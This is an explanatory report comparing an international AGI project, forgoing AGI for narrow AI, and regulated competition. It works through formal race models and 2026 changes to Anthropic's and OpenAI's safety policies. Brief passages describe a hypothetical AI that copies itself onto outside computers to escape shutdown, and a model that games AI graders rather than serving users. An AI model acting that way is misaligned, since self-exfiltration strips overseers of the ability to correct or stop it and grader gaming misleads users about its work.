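# One international AGI project, narrow AI, or a race: the strategic options for advanced AI

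## What are the options, and what do the words mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. The physicist Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out to build it. Some people think no company should. One group of proposals would have a single safety-focused project, overseen by several governments, build AGI and would bar everyone else from trying. Another would have nobody build AGI, at least for now, and would put the money and talent into AI for particular tasks. Both rest on the claim that races between companies and between states lead them to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

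A government cannot ban AGI without defining it, and the definitions in use differ enough to change what a ban would cover.

### The terms

Narrow AI does one task, or a small family of tasks, and its makers have to retrain it for anything else. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a standard example. Many narrow systems beat every human at their task, but their scope is predictable. Aguirre points out that a top chess program may play moves no person could foresee, but it will only play chess. The scope of general-purpose AI is uncertain. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text accurately, and because that takes many different skills, the model gained abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

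AGI lies at the far end of that generality, but people disagree about what qualifies. *An international project to develop AGI*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, defines it as a system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Aguirre's "full" AGI must match or beat top experts at essentially every cognitive task and also learn new skills. No single human can do that, so he compares it to a large group of leading experts combined. Such a system could take over a tax lawyer's work one week and a bridge engineer's the next without being retrained. Aguirre also recounts that leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that brings OpenAI $100 billion.

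AGI may already have arrived on the looser readings of the term. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two months later the business professor Ethan Mollick called a rival model from Anthropic "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to the blogger thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. So a law against AGI in Forethought's sense would probably have left every product on the market in late 2026 legal, but OpenAI would already have been breaking the law if it had used Brockman's reading.

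Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive work. Aguirre compares it with companies and nations, because it could run hundreds of times faster than a person and work with far more information at once. At that speed, a year of a research institute's desk work would take about a day.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes developing frontier AI as building "cutting-edge AI systems", so the term applies to different models over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* applied the term to GPT-6.2 Astra.

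"Cutting-edge" is hard to define in a statute, so the proposals use training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Aguirre estimates that the big models of early 2025 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without rest, they would need around a billion years to match that.

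There is no agreement on where to set a limit on this scale. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) suggested 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Forethought's draft treaty sets the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, or about fifty times GPT-4's training compute. Both groups expect the limit to change as better algorithms get more out of the same compute.

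Alignment is the question of whether an AI system does what people want it to do. Part of the difficulty is deciding which people, because obeying the user and serving the common interest of humanity conflict when the user asks for something harmful. Aguirre also separates behaving well from caring about the right things. An employee can follow every order with no commitment to the firm, and it is enormously hard to tell from outside whether an AI system cares or only behaves well. One mild, everyday failure is that GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant.

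Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. One example would be a system that copied itself onto outside computers before its operators tried to shut it down. Loss of control requires both bad alignment and enough capability to resist correction, which is why people fear it from AGI and not from AlphaFold. Solving alignment would not remove every danger. Aguirre's list includes the concentration of power in a handful of companies, and an AGI that obeyed its owners perfectly could make that worse.

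### Four courses

Forethought compares its international project with three alternatives: a US-only government project, private enterprise with regulation, and a global project led by the United Nations. Treating the UN project as a type of international project and adding the option of not building AGI leaves four options to compare.

| Course | Who builds the most capable AI | What the rules forbid | Who enforces them |
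|---|---|---|---|
| Competing private developers under regulation | Several companies | Particular unsafe practices, but not AGI as such | National regulators and courts |
| One country's national project | One government, or companies working for it | Whatever that government forbids at home | That government, with little reach abroad beyond export controls |
| Single international project with exclusivity | One body overseen by several governments | Training by anyone else above a compute limit | Member governments on their own territory, checking on each other |
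| Narrow AI, with AGI forgone | Many companies and public bodies, below the limit | AGI and superintelligence, for everyone | National governments first, then the parties to a treaty |

Regulated competition is the closest of these options to how AI had developed up to 2026, and where the regulation is weak it amounts to a race. Ho and colleagues gave a reason in 2023 to doubt that national rules are enough. Accidents and misuse cross borders, so a country with strict rules still suffers from a neighbour's lax ones, and the geopolitical rewards of fast development make governments reluctant to regulate strictly. The main advantage of regulated competition is that the alternatives put so much in one place. Even Forethought's author, who tentatively prefers an international project, worries that it would make worse decisions, be more bureaucratic and concentrate power more than well-regulated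 private development would.

A national project could end the race inside one country, but it would leave the race between countries unchanged or speed it up. The main objection in Forethought's note is that one state might gain sole control of superintelligence, which raises the risk of a world dictatorship. Other states would have reason to resist, and the note lists what they could threaten, from withholding chip-making machines to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Its author grants that many of these threats are far outside what anyone now thinks likely, but argues that governments would behave differently once they knew AGI was close and feared total disempowerment. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about a situation no government has faced.

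Exclusivity, the rule that only the project may train AI above the limit, separates the international project from ordinary scientific cooperation. Without it, the project would be one more competitor. A developer with no rivals can slow down without falling behind, and Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time, while AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, could be hugely valuable.

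The proposals to forgo AGI and to build it in a single world laboratory overlap a good deal. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed MAGIC, a consortium that would have a monopoly on advanced general systems, while anyone could still develop narrow AI outside it. They expect its first products to be scientific advances like AlphaFold. Aguirre wants powerful but controllable tools, some of them fairly general, in place of AGI. But he does not rule out building something stronger one day, once the science and the institutions are ready and humanity has deliberately chosen to. Both proposals would bar every company, and every state acting alone, from building AGI, but they differ on whether and how soon one laboratory should be exempt.

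The choice among these options depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Aguirre holds that superhuman general-purpose AI is inherently uncontrollable. If he is right, an international laboratory would not be a safe place to build it either. Since first writing the note, however, Forethought's author has come to give more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, in which case a monopoly would be much less useful.

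Two comparisons are common in this debate. A joint laboratory like CERN, the European particle-physics centre, pools countries' money and researchers to do the work itself. An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards for work done by others and checks that they comply.

The phrase "a CERN for AI" can mislead, because the CERN-like body that Ho and colleagues describe would do safety research and would not build AGI. The single project needs parts of both models, because it is a laboratory whose monopoly is meaningless unless somebody checks what the rest of the world is training. Hausenloy and colleagues doubt that an inspectorate would be enough on its own if it only audited finished models, since a system might rapidly gain dangerous abilities during training, before any auditor had seen it.

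### AI in late 2026

The leading developers in late 2026 were American and closely matched. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November, and China's Alibaba launched its Qwen4-Max in the same period. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. After GPT-6.2 Astra came out, thezvi reported that Fable still led that index at its maximum setting and tied with its rivals one setting lower. These models can take on long jobs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page says the model can work for days on loosely specified engineering tasks and hand parts of the job to more than a thousand subagents, which are also AI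 workers. It also gives the model a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, against 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports an experiment described by Anthropic in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and in eight days produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. All of this evidence about long jobs comes from Anthropic itself. In an outside test, the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for an employee.

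People who think the choice is urgent take little comfort from AI falling short of a good employee, because they worry most about AI that speeds up AI development. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for AI self-improvement, the capacity to accelerate the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Aguirre expects that capability will likely run away once AI systems match human researchers at AI research, and on that view governments have to agree on a limit before then. Forethought's author takes seriously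 a scenario in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, but has come to put more weight on a fairly muted version of the process, which would leave more time to choose.

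## Why would competition lead developers to take more risk?

Anyone who proposes to slow AI down with a joint laboratory or a ban needs to explain why developers would not slow down on their own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an answer using a simple algebraic model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can get there sooner by skimping on precautions.

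### Two teams and a gap

Each team starts with a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so adding safety reduces its progress by an equal amount. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if it wins with an AI that works and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins with an AI that works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

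In the model, a team with no rivals would choose total safety because it would win anyway. All the danger therefore comes from competition, but this is an assumption of the model, and anyone who agrees with Aguirre that superhuman general AI is inherently uncontrollable would reject it.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with a gap Δ between them, and suppose the leader picks safety s. The laggard has two choices. If it sits back, the leader wins and the laggard can expect s × (1 − e). If it undercuts, it has to go below the leader's safety by slightly more than Δ to get the higher score, so it wins with a safety of about s − Δ and can expect a payoff of s − Δ. Undercutting pays when

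s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So the leader can keep its lead only if its safety is at most Δ/e. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result, with the top team's safety equal to Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. The laggard then expects 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from sitting back and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from undercutting the leader, so it has no reason to cut safety further. With the same gap, if enmity falls to 0.2, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk drops to 50%. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader would need a gap of 0.5 to choose total safety.

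The teams can reach this outcome without planning it. If both start at total safety, the laggard can take the lead by dropping just below 0.9. The leader then lowers its own safety slightly to get back in front, the laggard lowers its safety further, and this continues until the leader is at 0.2 and the laggard at 0.1. The leader still wins, as it would have if both had stayed at total safety, but its expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.2, and the laggard's from 0.5 to 0.1.

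### The prisoner's dilemma and the security dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Armstrong's payoffs easily produce one. Suppose two equally capable teams have an enmity of 0.5, must choose between total safety and a safety of 0.8, and toss a coin if they tie. Each cell gives team A's expected payoff, followed by team B's.

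| | B stays at 1 | B cuts to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays at 1 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.4, 0.8 |
| A cuts to 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Developers A and B each gain by cutting safety, whatever the other does. So both cut it, and each gets a payoff of 0.6 instead of the 0.75 each would get if neither did.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a looser idea, the collective action problem, in which each company defects because of what it expects the others to do. The difference matters for policy because in a true prisoner's dilemma it doesn't help to convince company A that company B will be careful. A does best by cutting corners while B is careful. If A would be careful as long as B was, reassurance might be enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft on races between states, finds this second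 pattern when the temptation to trade safety for performance is neither very weak nor very strong. Each side will then hold back if and only if it expects the other to.

Developers can also take more risk because they misread their rivals. In a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour sees a threat and arms in reply, and both end up less secure although neither wanted a fight. Similarly, in the race model, a team acts on the gap and the enmity it believes in, which may be wrong. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the first atomic bomb as an example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and some of that worry lasted until the Trinity test of 1945. The American government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein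 later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

A footnote in the same paper, however, cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. So the race can't have been the only reason for the risks, and ending a race might not end the habits people formed in it.

### More teams, and better-informed teams

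Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams, n, and what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ. When μ is high, capability mostly determines who wins, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is near zero, the winner depends almost entirely on who skimps most, and the teams take no precautions.

If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose a safety of μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. And if everyone knows everything, the rule is Δ/e again, with Δ now the gap between the top two. Putting e = 1 and μ = 2 into the paper's formulas gives these risks of disaster:

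| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk in nearly every version of the model. When capabilities are public, this is because the second team is likely to be closer behind the first. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the formulas give a risk of about 3% with two teams and 1% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful thing anyone could do about the number of teams, which is an early argument for a single project.

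They were surprised to find that risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting a corner would help it win. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only your own when enmity and μ are both low, but never at maximum enmity.

"Racing to the Precipice" described AI research in 2013 as close to the case of total ignorance, since teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. In late 2026, companies release flagship models within days of each other and test them on the same benchmarks. Released models are therefore probably nearer to the public case, in which teams know each other's capabilities, though each company's unreleased work is still private.

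The most pessimistic results come from the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. When two teams are evenly matched, the gap Δ is zero, so with any enmity e, the rule Δ/e gives a safety level of zero. It's hard to believe that evenly matched teams that mildly dislike each other would abandon every precaution.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to Armstrong's model, so the team with the highest net score (capability minus safety) no longer always wins. Their "decisiveness" parameter, m, sets how much a lead in net score improves a team's odds. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins about 65% of the time when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because a team that may lose through bad luck anyway gains little by cutting corners. Early, uncertain research should therefore be safer than the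 final stage.

That also changes the finding about information. When teams learn about their rivals, they take less risk if they find they are far apart and more if they find they are nearly level. The increase in risk outweighs the reduction only when the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main worked case, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge above a decisiveness of 6 and safer below it. Total ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

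Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with one historical example for each of four combinations of secrecy and closeness. The examples don't test the argument, and a reader could probably find counterexamples for all four. In one, Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up the contest. The Americans could not check and believed they were behind, so they built faster. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of private information because the boast wasn't credible. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race among its rivals.

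### The prize and the shared danger

A developer has two separate reasons to hurry. Speed improves its chance of beating its rivals, and if it causes a catastrophe, much of the damage would fall on other people. Gan (2026) tries to work out how much each reason contributes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

In Gan's model, labs decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab stands to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that arrive earlier have better odds. Each lab will delay another month only if the delay improves safety enough to be worth it. When a common rule delays all the labs together, the only drawback is investors' ordinary impatience, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The labs as a group would therefore accept another month of delay whenever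 it lowered the total hazard by at least that much.

For a lab racing against others, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is that monthly impatience, κ is how strongly early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs it comes to about 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience makes up 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. In Gan's main scenario the racing labs get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule the journey takes 69 months and the chance is 6%.

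These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also infers κ, the pull of the contest, rather than measuring it. He assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then solves for the κ that would make them do so. The 7.5 points are therefore the part that impatience and shared danger don't explain.

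If the starting risk is 25%, the contest accounts for an average of 44% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main scenario. Below a starting risk of about 12%, no value of κ makes the assumed pace an equilibrium. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, though the risk during a headlong race should be higher than an overall estimate.

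The number of labs also affects the risk. If the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on how many labs there are, the risk would be 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

One lab limiting itself reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. Suppose one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the level that the common rule would set. The other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

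In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace by themselves, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. This result and Armstrong's can both hold, though they seem to conflict, because they concern different kinds of openness. Armstrong's teams learn how far ahead a rival is, so they can judge whether cutting corners would work, whereas Gan's labs receive the discoveries themselves, so no lab has a lead. But Gan concedes that real publication comes late and leaves things out, and that it would also help foreign rivals, which his model omits.

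### When safety knowledge backfires

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, developers should only sometimes share what they learn about safety. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At any moment, each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race and also the most likely to cause a disaster for both.

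Making the most powerful version of an AI system safer reduces the danger of each deployment, but it may also lead states that had been holding back to go ahead. This second effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the first. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3 and one side in the lead, both sides always deploy the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds off. Above 20%, the leader waits too. A discovery that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, because both sides would stop waiting and deploy.

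Sharing safety knowledge therefore lowers total risk when competitors are already deploying their riskiest systems, as intense rivals are more likely to do, because it can't make them any less cautious. It also lowers risk when the improvement is big enough to take the technology well past the tempting range. It can raise risk when competitors are holding back out of fear and the improvement is only partial. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait until they have a large improvement to share, or work on making a less powerful version safe so that states choose that one.

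In Gan's model, labs also respond to better safety research by speeding up, but this cancels only part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they put more computing power into capabilities, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. The effect is probably milder than in the other model because Gan's labs are always developing and change only their speed, while the other model's states can switch from not deploying at all to deploying recklessly. A total reversal of the benefit looks most plausible where fear is keeping a system from being deployed at all.

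Stafford and colleagues argue that a narrow gap can be safer than a wide one, whereas the two-team rule Δ/e suggests that a wide gap is always safer. A state that is far behind gives up, but one that is only somewhat behind may gamble on technology it barely understands if it badly wants to win. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance more safely. According to the summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk falls as the laggard catches up if the two sides are highly adversarial and the laggard is already fairly capable. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the risk rises as the gap closes.

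This makes it hard to know which developer to help. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when a government changes the price developers pay for computing power. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful. One likely reason is that the subsidy makes the race closer without giving the more careful developer a large enough lead to take extra precautions.

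### How strong are the assumptions?

The simplest model needs one team to win everything, safety to cost speed, and the teams to be unable to bind themselves.

Winning may be worth less than Armstrong assumed. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, point out that companies often do better by entering a market second, since they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. The AI race may also have no end, in which case it still rewards speed, but less so for a company with a comfortable lead. In Gan's model, halving the effect of arrival dates on the odds cuts the risk from 75% to 49%, which is still very high.

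The assumption that only the winner's safety matters errs in the opposite direction, because losing teams also run tests that could go wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more the eventual loser's conduct affects overall safety, the less care every team takes, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

Enmity (e) also depends on the size of the prize, not just on how much the rivals dislike each other. It can be low between bitter rivals if the prize is small, such as a slightly better fighter jet, or between friends even if the prize is huge. For example, Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would take serious risks to beat the United States to a new weapon. The models don't provide a value of e for any actual pair of AI companies, or for the United States and China, and the result depends heavily on that value.

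A developer's safety tax, the speed it loses by being careful, is just as uncertain. Armstrong's model fixes the tax at one point of progress for every point of safety. But a system that does what its users ask is also a better product, so some safety work may pay for itself. This is one way commercial incentives might solve alignment, which the Forethought paper treats as possible. If safety work didn't slow developers down, the race in Armstrong's model would be harmless, however much the teams hated each other.

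A broader objection is that most industries compete fiercely without racing to the bottom on safety. Drug companies also want to be first, and Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation for their caution is that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of failures. Developers may also fear a disaster regardless of what it would cost them. Each of these replies changes a different part of the model, and the table shows the effect of each on the example with a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5. These cases are not in Armstrong's paper, and the size of every change is arbitrary.

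| Reply | What changes | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.2 | 80% |
| Customers reward caution | A point of safety costs only half a point of score | 0.4 | 60% |
| Everyone fears a shared disaster | A disaster is worth −1 to every team, not 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Liability | A disaster is worth −1 to the team that causes it and 0 to the other | 0.8 | 20% |
| Regulation | No team may go below a safety of 0.7 | 0.8 | 20% |

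The rows on fear and liability use the same penalty, so they are comparable, and liability deters undercutting far more. A laggard that fears a shared disaster may suffer one even if it doesn't undercut the leader, because the leader may cause it. Fear therefore deters the laggard only through the extra risk that undercutting would add. Under liability, the laggard pays only if it causes the disaster itself, and then it pays a great deal.

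Armstrong's scale always sets disaster at 0 and victory at 1, so a greater fear of disaster shows up as lower enmity (e). If the gap between victory and disaster doubles while the dislike of losing stays the same, e falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Developers who believed that the disaster would kill everyone, and who thought a rival's victory far less bad than that, would have an e close to zero and would hardly race. Gan summarises a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms race forever when the risk is low and don't race when it is high. This seems to me the most serious theoretical objection to the argument that competition leads developers to take more risk.

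But it works only if developers believe the danger is real. Askell and colleagues warn that a company that is overconfident about its own system will spend too little on precautions.

They also give reasons why the other incentives may be weaker for AI than for drugs or cars:

- Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, so they can't pay more for a safer one. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if a failure could be irreversible.
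- Many of the people whom an accident would hurt are neither customers nor owners. A company can't pay damages beyond what it owns, and after a big enough catastrophe no court might be able to collect. The penalty in the liability row therefore has a ceiling, and it is lowest, relative to the harm, for the accidents that matter most.
- Regulators have trouble measuring the risk as well, and companies can move to a country with looser rules. If AI advances suddenly, the law may arrive after the event.

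Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they say they don't believe this. Staff and investors often care how a product affects people, which pushes companies towards caution. They add that describing companies as pure profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling. Telling every laboratory that its rivals are about to cut corners can surely be self-fulfilling too.

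A treaty and a single project are both meant to change the last assumption, that nobody can commit. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust between developers, large gains from cooperating, small losses for a developer that cooperates when others don't, small gains from cheating, and heavy losses for all if everyone cheats. Trust changes what developers expect each other to do, and the other four conditions change the payoffs in the two-by-two table.

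Cooperation doesn't always need an outside enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The deal can be self-enforcing, because each side may lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. A shared speed limit is harder to sustain in Gan's model, because a lab that secretly sped up while the others complied would improve its odds of winning the prize.

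## Have AI companies traded safety for speed?

Every leading AI developer has rivals, so outsiders cannot compare these companies with one that faces no competition to see whether competition has made them less careful. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI both mention competitors in their safety rules, which is the best evidence that competition affects how careful they promise to be. There is much less evidence that either has skipped a precaution to beat a rival. Both stopped some work for safety reasons in the summer and autumn of 2026.

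### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, restated the company's 2023 promise not to train or deploy a model capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. However, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

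Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Its stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the precautions it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those the whole industry should take. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide precautions unilaterally.

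The lists differ most for the most powerful systems. For AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, the industry list calls for strong arguments that the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that even users backed by leading states couldn't use it to cause one. Anthropic's own list has ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic alignment tests. The company adds that, acting alone, it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

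Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, which an appendix sets out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
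| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table omits a close race in which at least one rival is careless, even though race models predict the most danger there. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case or when it can't tell which situation it is in, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. The leading developers were closely matched in November 2026, so the promise for a company with a clear lead would probably not have applied to any of them. The promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, and one secretive company could be enough to keep Anthropic from getting it.

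"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard, so the promises to delay were never meant for ordinary releases. In February it meant roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic had replaced this with two tests. A model qualifies if it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic added that the doubling test would not be met if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other factors kept the overall pace level.

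In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it had always had that freedom. In version 3.4 the company goes slightly further and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the table doesn't cover. The old promise was valuable because others could hold the company to it, and they can hardly hold it to a promise to consider pausing.

There is a reasonable case for the change. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a perverse incentive in the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could oblige Anthropic to take very costly precautions or even pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. This was becoming a problem in practice. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed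 its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Anthropic has less reason to play down a danger if admitting it doesn't trigger a pause, so outsiders should learn more about the risks. But they have less assurance that Anthropic will pause because of them.

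When Anthropic changed the policy, it also said that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, had not yet arisen. So it weakened its promise because of competition it expected. This supports the claim about races, since developers in the race models also act on what they expect rivals to do. But it doesn't show that Anthropic has trained or released any AI model that the old promise would have stopped.

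OpenAI made a narrower exception in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they require. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It set itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have actually changed.
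- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably more protective than the rival's.

Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). The clause is stricter than Anthropic's policy in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, so the public should know when it uses the clause. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little to the total, and each new developer could make the same argument about its own system. The requirement to stay more protective limits the use of this argument, but OpenAI decides for itself whether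 it has met that requirement.

The clause may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August, the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### What departing staff say

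Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

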